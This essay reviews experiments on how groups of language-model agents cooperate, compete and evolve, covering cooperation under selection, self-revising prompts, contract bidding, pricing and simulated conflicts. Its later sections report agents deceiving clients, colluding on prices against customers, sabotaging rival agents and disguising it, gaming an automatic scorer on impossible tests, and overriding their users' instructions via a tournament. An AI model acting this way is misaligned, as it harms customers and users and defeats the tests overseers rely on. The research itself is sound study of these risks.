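Claude's populations became much more cooperative in three of the five runs. GPT-4o's became less cooperative in all five, and in several of Gemini's, cooperation rose for a while and then collapsed. Claude's first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources in the three successful runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This looks like the threshold that evolutionary theory predicts for reciprocators, although five runs are too few to be sure.

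When donors could also give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of a recipient's, Claude's populations did even better. Gemini's agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters and ended up with fewer resources than they did without it.

Selection may not have caused all of the change in the agents' strategies. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Claude may tend to make advice more generous when rewriting it, and GPT-4o less generous, whatever the payoffs.

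### Two players or sixty-four

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) to test whether cooperation survives selection among newer models. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs. Each simulated population started with 12 agents, four of each attitude. The simulation copied higher-earning agents more often, with each copy replacing another agent, until only one attitude was left. It ran 500 times for each model and each of three prompt styles.

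Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies narrowly won the other two. With the plainest prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier work.

The average payoffs per round for Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies explain why.

| | Meets an aggressive strategy | Meets a cooperative strategy |
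|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Cooperative | 1.89 | 2.98 |

A single round of this game is a prisoner's dilemma, but over 1,000 rounds the cooperative strategies earned more than the aggressive ones against either type of opponent. They retaliated, so an aggressor could not exploit them for long, and they had plenty of time to benefit from cooperating with each other.

This advantage was fragile. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping by accident, aggressive strategies took over more often in all 12 combinations. With the same error rate and eight of the 12 agents starting out aggressive, aggressive strategies took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected if payoffs had made no difference.

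Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a much bleaker result in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users, who each chose one of six models and asked it for either a "collective" or an "exploitative" strategy. The strategies then played one of three group games for 20 rounds. After each generation, the 64 highest earners kept their choices, while the others mostly copied successful users, with a 10% chance of a random change.

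In the public goods game, each contribution doubles in value and the whole group shares it equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1. In the shared-resource game, if everyone takes half of what they could, the stock recovers fully each round and each player earns 40 over the whole game. If everyone takes as much as they can, each player gets 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

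The table shows which instruction was ahead at the end of all 100 simulations, and the population's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative, 20% | Exploitative, 12% |
| Collective risk | Exploitative, 52% | Exploitative, 20% |
| Shared resource | Collective, 73% | Exploitative, 5% |

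The populations in groups of four were still mixed after 200 generations, so "ahead" there means only that one combination of model and instruction was more common than any other.

Willis and colleagues also report that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first, which seems to conflict with Zúñiga Bolívar's finding. But their evidence for this comes from groups of agents that all used the same model, with no selection. In the shared-resource game, groups with many exploitative agents did better with the older Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B than with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini. Mistral's strategies hardly differed between the two instructions, so it may have done better partly because it failed to exploit others when asked to. The newer models may just be better at following a harmful instruction.

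### Why the results differ

The number of players in each game probably explains much of the difference. With two players, retaliation hurts only the player who defected. In a group of 64, an agent that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the 62 others. An agent that contributes 1 to the public good gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

In small groups, cooperators can also end up together by chance. If half the users want collective strategies, about one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of them, and its members earn far more than most. An all-collective group of 64 practically never forms. Willis and colleagues suggest that this effect, a form of Nowak's group selection, is why collective strategies won the shared-resource game in small groups.

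The two studies also differ in other ways, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds in one study and 20 in the other. Zúñiga Bolívar tested each model's strategies separately, while Willis and colleagues let strategies from all six models compete, so the best exploitative strategy from any model could spread. That strategy usually came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose exploitative strategies defected very consistently.

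Population size also matters, but its effect is opposite to that of group size. Huynh, Pham and colleagues measured this with a different collective-risk game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, which makes a fair share 20 per player. If the pool falls short, each player has a known probability of losing all its remaining units.

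Five models played 3,950 of these games. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always contributed exactly its fair share. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. If five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent play this way, the pool reaches 118 and misses its target. With a 90% risk of losing everything, each Gemini agent then keeps 2 units on average and the Qwen agent 2.2. Qwen therefore does better than the rest of its group, even though all six would have kept 20 if it had contributed 2 more.

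Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, where all the agents play in one group, Qwen did best. At 90% risk, the groups that selection produced would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model were picked at random. In a population of 30 that forms new groups at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. It overtook Qwen once the population reached seven or eight. The same logic applies to spite in evolutionary theory, where harming others is most advantageous among a few close rivals.

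| Study | Players per game | Population | What selection favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zúñiga Bolívar | 2 | 12 | Cooperation, unless errors or an aggressive majority intervened |
| Willis and colleagues | 4 | 512 | Exploitation in two games, cooperation in one |
| Willis and colleagues | 64 | 512 | Exploitation in all three games |
| Huynh and colleagues | 6 | 6 | The model that contributed least |
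| Huynh and colleagues | 6 | 30 | The fair-share model, at moderate and high risk |

Cooperation therefore seems most likely when agents interact in small groups but compete for survival in a large population. A few leading AI systems sharing one resource would be the least likely to cooperate, because each could gain an advantage by harming the others.

Cooperation may also depend on which agents interact. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents passed on and altered their prompts over 100 generations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation lasted, but its stability depended heavily on the shape of the network connecting the agents. Huynh and colleagues also cite a study by Luis Celiktemel and others in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individual agents but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

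### Cooperation out of habit

The agents in Huynh and colleagues' study changed neither their goals nor their instructions, and most hardly adjusted their contributions to the level of risk. Four of the five models contributed roughly a fair share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, which could only reduce their own payoff and helped nobody. In 1,000 games against partners that followed fixed rules, the models played the most profitable strategy only 186 times, and each time that strategy was to contribute the fair share.

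Part of this came from the prompt, which didn't specify the agent's goal. When Huynh and colleagues told each agent that only its own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini's fell from 20 to 1.4. Both still contributed about 20 units when the risk was 10%, although an agent maximising its average payoff would have kept its money.

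An agent that cooperates whatever happens gives its partners no reason to cooperate, so a habit of this kind is not a cooperative norm. Habitual cooperation may survive in a friendly population, but it is easy to exploit, and a system that could revise its own strategy might drop the habit as soon as it noticed that cooperating was wasteful.

### Losing a trait that nobody priced

Selection can also change agents in ways nobody intended. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same multiplication problem in each of 25 rounds, with new numbers each time. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the simulation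 replaced it with a new one whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other charged them 1 for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote and did not fine mistakes. A control group had no payments and lost two randomly chosen agents each round. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Market | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Tokens at start | Tokens at end |
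|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though the market never penalised it, because the model needs to write out its working to get the answer right. By the end, the agents' prompts contained lines like "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

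The agents could not have planned any of this, because they didn't know how the market's payments worked, received no feedback and had no memory. The model that rewrote their prompts didn't know about the payments either. The control group, which had no selection, also addresses the weakness in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. Its accuracy appeared to rise, though not by a statistically significant amount, which suggests that rewriting alone may have made the prompts more careful. The improvement in the first market may be partly due to this effect, but the collapse in the second was in the opposite direction.

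These agents never dealt with each other, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether selection favours cooperation. But cooperation often depends on work that uses tokens, such as reading a partner's code or checking its record. If buyers pay only for quick results, a market could select against agents that do this work, even if nobody intends to make agents less trustworthy.

### How an agent rewrites itself

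Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Agents of Change*, let agents revise how they played Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect resources, build settlements and race to ten points. The opponent was a conventional program that looks two moves ahead. In the simpler version, one language-model agent plays and another, called the evolver, improves its prompt:

1. The evolver reads the results of recent games and the history of earlier prompts.
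2. It can look through local files and search the web for advice on strategy.
3. It edits the player's prompt.
4. The player uses the new prompt in five games on a small board.
5. After ten rounds of this, the prompt with the best score goes through a final test of ten games on the full board.

The scores below are average points per game.

| Model | Basic prompt | Strategy prompt written by people | Prompt revised by the evolver |
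|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Large | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

In the more ambitious version, a team of agents started with a blank file and wrote the player's code. One agent analysed each game, others researched the rules and suggested strategies, and another wrote the next version. The best programs averaged 2.7 to 2.8 points, while a player that moved at random averaged 2.3.

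Belle and colleagues' agents changed their strategy by revising the prompt or the code, but always in order to win. As with the research agents of Srikanth and colleagues, this counts as self-modification only if we treat the evolver and the player as one system. The game has a single winner and the opponent never adapted, so the agents had little opportunity to cooperate.

Zúñiga Bolívar's study includes a simpler kind of self-revision in a setting where cooperation was possible. With one style of prompt, the model criticised and rewrote its own draft strategies before they entered the population. The table shows the percentage of runs in which aggressive strategies took over.

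| Model and draft | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first draft | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised | 23 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first draft | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised | 21 | 36 | 56 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first draft | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
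| Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised | 27 | 32 | 62 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, first draft | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, revised | 4 | 25 | 28 | 60 |

Aggressive strategies did better after revision in all 16 comparisons, although some of the differences are too small to mean much. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that self-revision may make aggressive populations more likely.

With an aggressive majority and no errors, Claude's revised aggressive strategies took over in 59% of runs, up from 12% for its first ones. They had become more successful largely by cooperating more, even though they kept the label "aggressive". They earned 2.43 per round against each other, compared with 1.00 for the first strategies and 3 for full cooperation. So if the other populations earn about 3 per round, the average payoff at the end falls only from about 2.8 to 2.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash's revised aggressive strategies earned just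 1.49 against each other, so a takeover by those would do much more damage.

### Rewriting instructions to win contracts

Revision may be more dangerous when an agent can gain by misleading someone. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each has a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. A client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the agents say. Afterwards, an agent reviews the session, including its opponent's moves, and rewrites its own instructions. Another copy of GPT-4o checks every claim against the private profiles.

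The six models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. When their instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, one revision raised their average win rate from about 6% to 37%. The share of turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 48% to 63%.

Revising their instructions made the models in Ying and colleagues' experiment deceive more and win more often. This doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy. Deception didn't emerge during revision, because the models had already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before it. Its stability is also unproven, because each agent revised its instructions only once and nobody tested whether a population of deceivers could resist a rare honest newcomer.

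The comparison with honesty is also weak. Gemini won every contract after revising its instructions under guidance to be truthful. But by the auditor's count, both Gemini and Kimi made more deceptive claims per session after this guidance (5.3 to 5.4) than after unguided revision (about 3.7), although those claims appeared in fewer turns. When Qwen applied strategies from one scenario to nine new ones, it won all nine contracts after guidance to deceive and six after guidance to be honest. The difference is only three contracts, and Qwen may have been deceptive in both cases.

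The results about self-knowledge are more worrying. After unguided revision, the agents recognised all of their own deception when asked about it. After guidance to deceive, Gemini recognised only 67% and Qwen 70%. A partner would therefore learn less by asking such an agent whether it had been honest, even if the agent answered sincerely.

The agents' goal of winning the contract never changed, and nothing in the game gave them a reason to be honest, because clients did not come back, share reviews or check the bidders' claims. The experiment shows that language models can quickly learn to deceive under those conditions, but not that they would deceive partners who could find out and retaliate.

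### One prompt for two sellers

Revision can also improve cooperation between agents at the expense of outsiders. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had two agents sell competing products in a simulated market. Each agent set its own price and could see the other's price, but not the other's costs or sales. Both followed the same strategic advice. After each set of markets, a separate language model read both sellers' full records and rewrote the advice, for three rounds. The model was told not to use the advice to pass secrets between the sellers.

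The sellers charged above-competitive prices even without the advice. Three rounds of revision did not significantly change their total profit, but their prices became steadier and they shared the profit more evenly. Each seller's profit moved closer to what its product would earn if a single company owned both products (p = 0.03). The revised advice was to keep a stable discount relative to each other and avoid charging identical prices, and it also worked in markets that were not used to optimise it.

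The sellers had already found a way to cooperate at their customers' expense, and the advice helped them settle on one version of it. Agents in repeated games and program games also have to choose among many possible arrangements. A shared adviser makes the choice much easier because it can see both sides' records and give both the same rule.

A shared optimiser rewrote the sellers' instructions, and their goal of making a profit stayed the same. They were more like two shops taking advice from one consultant than two rivals that each modify themselves. If each seller had its own optimiser, working only from that seller's records, the revisions might just as easily lead them to undercut each other.

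## How do current AI agents behave when their goals collide?

The sellers and bidders in those experiments competed for money but couldn't disable their rivals. Other researchers have given language-model agents that option, though these agents can't rewrite their own goals either.

### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides the simplest test of whether agents strike first. In each round, two agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The agents know only how the outcomes rank. Attacking a rival that does nothing is best, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing is worst. Within a single round, this is the prisoner's dilemma ranking. Games without an attack stopped after ten rounds, but the agents were told only that the number of rounds was unknown.

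Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, announcing that there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting the agents post public messages. Four models each played 20 games of every version, for 320 games in all. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

| Model | Basic game | Third agent | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
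| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 42.5 |

The agents also wrote private notes explaining each choice. GPT-5 argued that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet did nothing in the first round to see whether both sides could settle into peace. It later wrote that attacking would give up continuing good outcomes for a single better one.

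The models may differ in how they understood the rules as well as in how aggressive they are. The instructions don't specify whether the benefits of peace add up from round to round. If the payoff ranking applies to the game as a whole, attacking is better whatever the rival does, and GPT-5 was right. Suppose instead that each peaceful round brings another payoff of 3, while a surprise attack brings 5 and ends the game. With a discount factor of δ, lasting peace is then worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5 if δ is above 0.4. The game is then a stag hunt, and Sonnet's choice makes sense as long as it expects its rival to hold back too.

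Telling agents when the game would end had the largest effect, even though all the games had the same maximum length. Agents reasoned backwards from round ten and concluded that they should attack at once. Three quarters of these wars began in the first round.

A third agent makes war more likely partly because one more agent might attack. Since 51 of the 52 wars in the basic game began in the first round, each model's war rate lets us estimate roughly how often a single agent attacked. GPT-5 Mini's war rate was about 75%, which is what we would expect if each of the two agents attacked half the time. If every agent had attacked as often as before, adding a third would have raised the overall war rate from 65% to about 71%. It rose to 81%, and most of the extra increase came from Sonnet, which had never attacked in the two-agent game. The agents also wrote more in their notes about the danger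 that another agent would attack first.

Allowing messages reduced the number of wars from 52 to 34. By Chupilkin's description of the game, agents could not read each other's messages until the round after they were sent, yet first-round wars still fell from 51 to 33. Expecting to be able to talk seems to have been enough to make some agents wait. Agents later used the messages to maintain the peace. One GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round in advance. Nothing enforced this rule, and an agent that had decided to attack would lose the advantage of surprise by following it.

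### Role-played nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports on 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the opposing leaders, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

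Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents made its chosen action more extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear threats or strikes.

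As in Chupilkin's experiment, a known end made agents more aggressive. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. In one of these games, it was restrained for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike on the last turn. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, partly because of GPT-5.2's record.

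Claude's announcements also became less reliable as the stakes rose. It did what it said 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. This is the weakness of reputation that Miller and colleagues described, where a system keeps its word until it can gain more from a single betrayal than from being trusted.

However, these games are weak evidence of how AI systems would treat each other when acting for themselves. The models played national leaders whose briefings gave them personalities and ambitions, and some scenarios included warnings that an opportunity might not come again or that backing down would encourage other rivals. Every game ended with a winner, so a compromise couldn't count as success for both sides. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the victim couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate attack.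 With only 21 games, one unusual game can change a model's results considerably. The simulations are better evidence of what the models have learned about human strategy, which would matter if, as Kokotajlo fears, AI systems learn from people how to respond to threats.

### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more realistic conflict, modelled on something the company had seen in actual use. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to convert a program on a shared server from Python, each into a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The program could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could succeed. Nobody told the agents to compete or gave them a role to play. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and observed each run for four hours.

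The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the server and sometimes disguised their interference as somebody else's. Some of the sabotage kept running without further decisions by the agent that had started it.

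The fight began with a misunderstanding, since each agent was only following its instructions. Blattman lists this kind of misperception as a cause of war, but Clifton's taxonomy leaves it out. The agents also fought despite being copies of one another, which was the only exception Turchin allowed when he predicted that advanced agents would always go to war.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Runs in the fourth group had no settlement after four hours.

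| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or without a settlement |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% by truce |

The agents that reached a truce had worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They often apologised in notes left on the server, removed their harmful code, explained the problem and asked a human to decide. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do, so they kept escalating.

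The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. This was possible because a lockout can be undone. If the attack had destroyed the other agents, the same behaviour would have counted as a victory by force. The truces are therefore encouraging for conflicts in which early mistakes can be reversed, but much less so for the first strikes discussed earlier.

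### A tournament instead of a fight

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by holding a tournament. They agreed to test how well the program performed in each programming language and to let the winner keep the codebase. In one run, the agent working in Rust won, and the other two accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

The tournament served much the same purpose as the lottery Powell proposed for indivisible prizes, but unlike in a fair lottery, an agent could influence the odds through the choice of test. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The others could still gain by agreeing, because even a 10% chance of winning was better than continuing to fight if endless sabotage would leave no version working.

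The losers kept their word even though nothing stopped them from resuming the sabotage after they saw the result. This suggests that these models treat an agreement as a reason to act, at least when the stakes are low and the other side behaves well.

Giving up an instruction is also the closest any agent in these experiments came to changing its goals to reach an agreement. It is a weak example, because the agents neither adopted new goals nor proved to each other that they had dropped the old ones.

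The agents made the deal without consulting their users. The users whose agents lost might have preferred a working program in the wrong language to an unusable one in the right language. They might also have known something that mattered more than speed, such as which language their staff could maintain. The tournament ended the conflict just as well as a truce in which the agents stop and ask a human, but it took the choice of language away from the users.

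### When every agent makes the same move

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices in the same situation, which can cause trouble. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. With the usual payoffs, two agents that always make the same move get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. Agents that were sure their moves would match would therefore have good reason to cooperate, but similarity alone did not lead these agents to that conclusion.

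In another experiment, agents had to share a computer system that could accept only a limited number of jobs. Without a way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but all of them doing it at once made the system almost useless.

Similarity can also help agents cooperate at somebody else's expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where they sold the same product and paid the same wholesale price. Each had instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one of them pointed out that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

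Suppose four sellers each pay 10 per unit and agree to charge 20, and customers buy 100 units a round from whoever is cheapest. Each seller then sells 25 units and makes 250 a round. A seller that drops its price to 19 sells all 100 units and makes 900 that round, but it makes nothing afterwards if the others then cut their prices to 10 for good. Keeping to the agreement is worth 250/(1 − δ), where δ is the value of next round's profit relative to this round's, so no seller gains by undercutting if δ is at least about 0.72. With eight sellers, each makes only 125 a round and the threshold rises to 0.86. Under the agreement, customers pay 1,000 more each round than they would if the price were 10.

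Even without a private channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public price list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. The evidence for collusion is weaker here, because competing sellers would also charge the same price if it were close to the wholesale price. However, the sellers in Tian's experiment, which could see each other's prices but not talk, charged more than they would have under competition.

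### Agents that gave up their own success

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also coordinated without permission during 2026, in tests that should have kept them apart. The most detailed evidence about why agents do this comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the evaluator METR published in August 2026. The investigation examined about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found a way to exchange messages. Each agent had its own test to pass, but many of the tests were impossible, so the agents worked together on ways to get passing scores from the automatic scorer anyway.

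Some of this work needed a volunteer to try something that would probably ruin its own attempt, so that the other agents could learn from the result. Long-running agents recruited volunteers from among those with little computing budget left, and sometimes pressured them heavily.

METR (2026) quotes the reasoning of several volunteers. One was worried about wasting its very large remaining budget. After other agents urged it to go ahead, it decided its own prospects might already be close to zero and wrote "Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to take part because "We should obey collective", then tried to put it off for two hours. It apparently went ahead after a recruiter told it that the information would save hundreds of others. After a third accepted a risky experiment and never reported back, the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

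Many of these volunteers sacrificed little. They often believed that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did, or had almost run out of time. Suppose a volunteer has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.02 expected successes of its own and adds 3 among the others. Helping is then worthwhile even if it cares about each of the others only 1% as much as itself.

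Not every agent was willing to take such risks. The agent that first suggested one kind of experiment planned to run an ambitious version itself, then cancelled it because the danger to its own result outweighed the benefit. Investigators used an AI model to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the group's largest project. The model found a wish to help the others in 21 of them and an interest in the scorer in 97, so most of the agents had something to gain for themselves.

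The agents still helped more than self-interest would explain. They freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tests, and explicit trades were rare. METR did not notice any agents free-riding by leaving the generally useful work to others. An agent that volunteered when its run was about to end could expect nothing in return, unlike a player in a repeated game.

The Tel Aviv University sociology researcher Or Rubin offers three possible explanations in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Models trained to be agreeable may give in to pressure, they may have picked up ideas of solidarity and self-sacrifice from human writing, or training may have rewarded them for a group's success. The last explanation has some support. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to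 achieve objectives together, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Anderson also reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others. None of this establishes how much each cause contributed.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to search the records because there were too many to read by hand. They saw no sign that it had lied but were not confident they would have noticed a lie, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The quotations from individual agents are therefore stronger evidence than the counts.

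Loyalty of this kind would be risky among rivals. An agent that gives up its own success whenever the group asks is like CooperateBot, and anyone who can pass as a member of the group can exploit it. The OpenAI agents had a mild version of this problem when one accidentally posted a message under another's name and set off an action that nobody had approved. Some agents then began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents adopted signatures during the period METR studied, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

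### Does greater ability bring more peace?

Anthropic's test of conflict over the codebase seems to support the hope that more capable systems will fight less. The older models mostly kept fighting, while Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce. Stronger models also did better in a separate test of whom to trust, and an agent that can tell who is lying has less reason to treat everyone as an enemy. In that test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more common, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed close to 85%.

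Anthropic concludes, more cautiously, that a model's ability and its willingness to cooperate are separate. A more capable agent can also use force faster and more effectively, and the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before agreeing to a truce. All the models in the study came from one company, which changed their training as well as making them more capable, so we can't tell from the study which of these changes produced the truces.

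Results from other companies' models are mixed. In Chupilkin's game, GPT-5 went to war more often than the smaller GPT-5 Mini. When messages were available, GPT-5 did so 90% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 30%. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected almost every time in one-shot games but cooperated under the right mechanisms. A better strategist will notice when it can gain by attacking and when it can gain from an agreement, so greater skill can lead to more conflict or more cooperation, depending on the situation.

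In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed any such temptation. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks that required information held by different agents. An agent could copy its information to others without losing anything, and all ten had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. The researchers compared the number of tasks completed over 20 rounds with the number a simple program would complete by asking for everything it needed and answering every request.

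OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as the program, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 79%. To find out why some models did badly, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time.

| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automatic | Replies automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
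| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

When the system answered every request automatically, o3 performed almost perfectly, so it understood the task. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 did badly because it withheld or delayed information, though it had no reason to, since helping others reduced nobody's revenue. A small payment for sharing improved the results of models with this problem, which suggests that they were responding more to their own rewards than to the instruction to help the group.

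General ability and cooperation were almost uncorrelated across the eight models in this experiment (r = 0.16). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only eight models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The models also date from 2025. Still, a more capable model can cooperate much less than a weaker one from the same company, as o3 did compared with o3-mini.

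Training may explain how agents treat rivals better than ability does. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist being exploited by other agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this change, which didn't require a more capable model, partly to the new training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8.

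### Who benefits when agents agree?

The agents that agreed on prices and those that worked together to fool a scorer found a shared interest, divided the profits or the work, and mostly kept their agreements. The price agreements could even count as a cooperative norm. But they came at customers' expense, and fooling the scorer undermined a test that people relied on. Collusion is therefore a third possible outcome when AI systems deal with each other, alongside mutual destruction and norms that people would welcome.

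Less conflict among AI systems is not always better for people, because some conflicts pass something of value on to others instead of destroying it. Customers benefit when sellers undercut each other, but nobody benefits when three agents sabotage the same server, not even the people who gave them their instructions.

The same problem could be much more serious with self-modifying systems. If two of them merged their values in proportion to their strength, they might avoid a war but give no weight to people too weak to threaten either side. The experiments with current agents show nothing on this scale, but the tournament over the codebase had a similar structure. The agents chose a rule that suited the agents involved in the negotiation, which didn't include their users.

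Training against one kind of failure can make another more likely. Anderson expects team training to make agents too ready to adopt a group's aims, and competitive training to encourage exploitation and fights over power. If developers reward agents for individual contributions to a team, the agents may hide their work or claim credit for others' work. An agent that sticks firmly to its assigned goal is harder for a group to recruit, but it may also be harder for people to correct and more likely to fight when someone else's task gets in its way.

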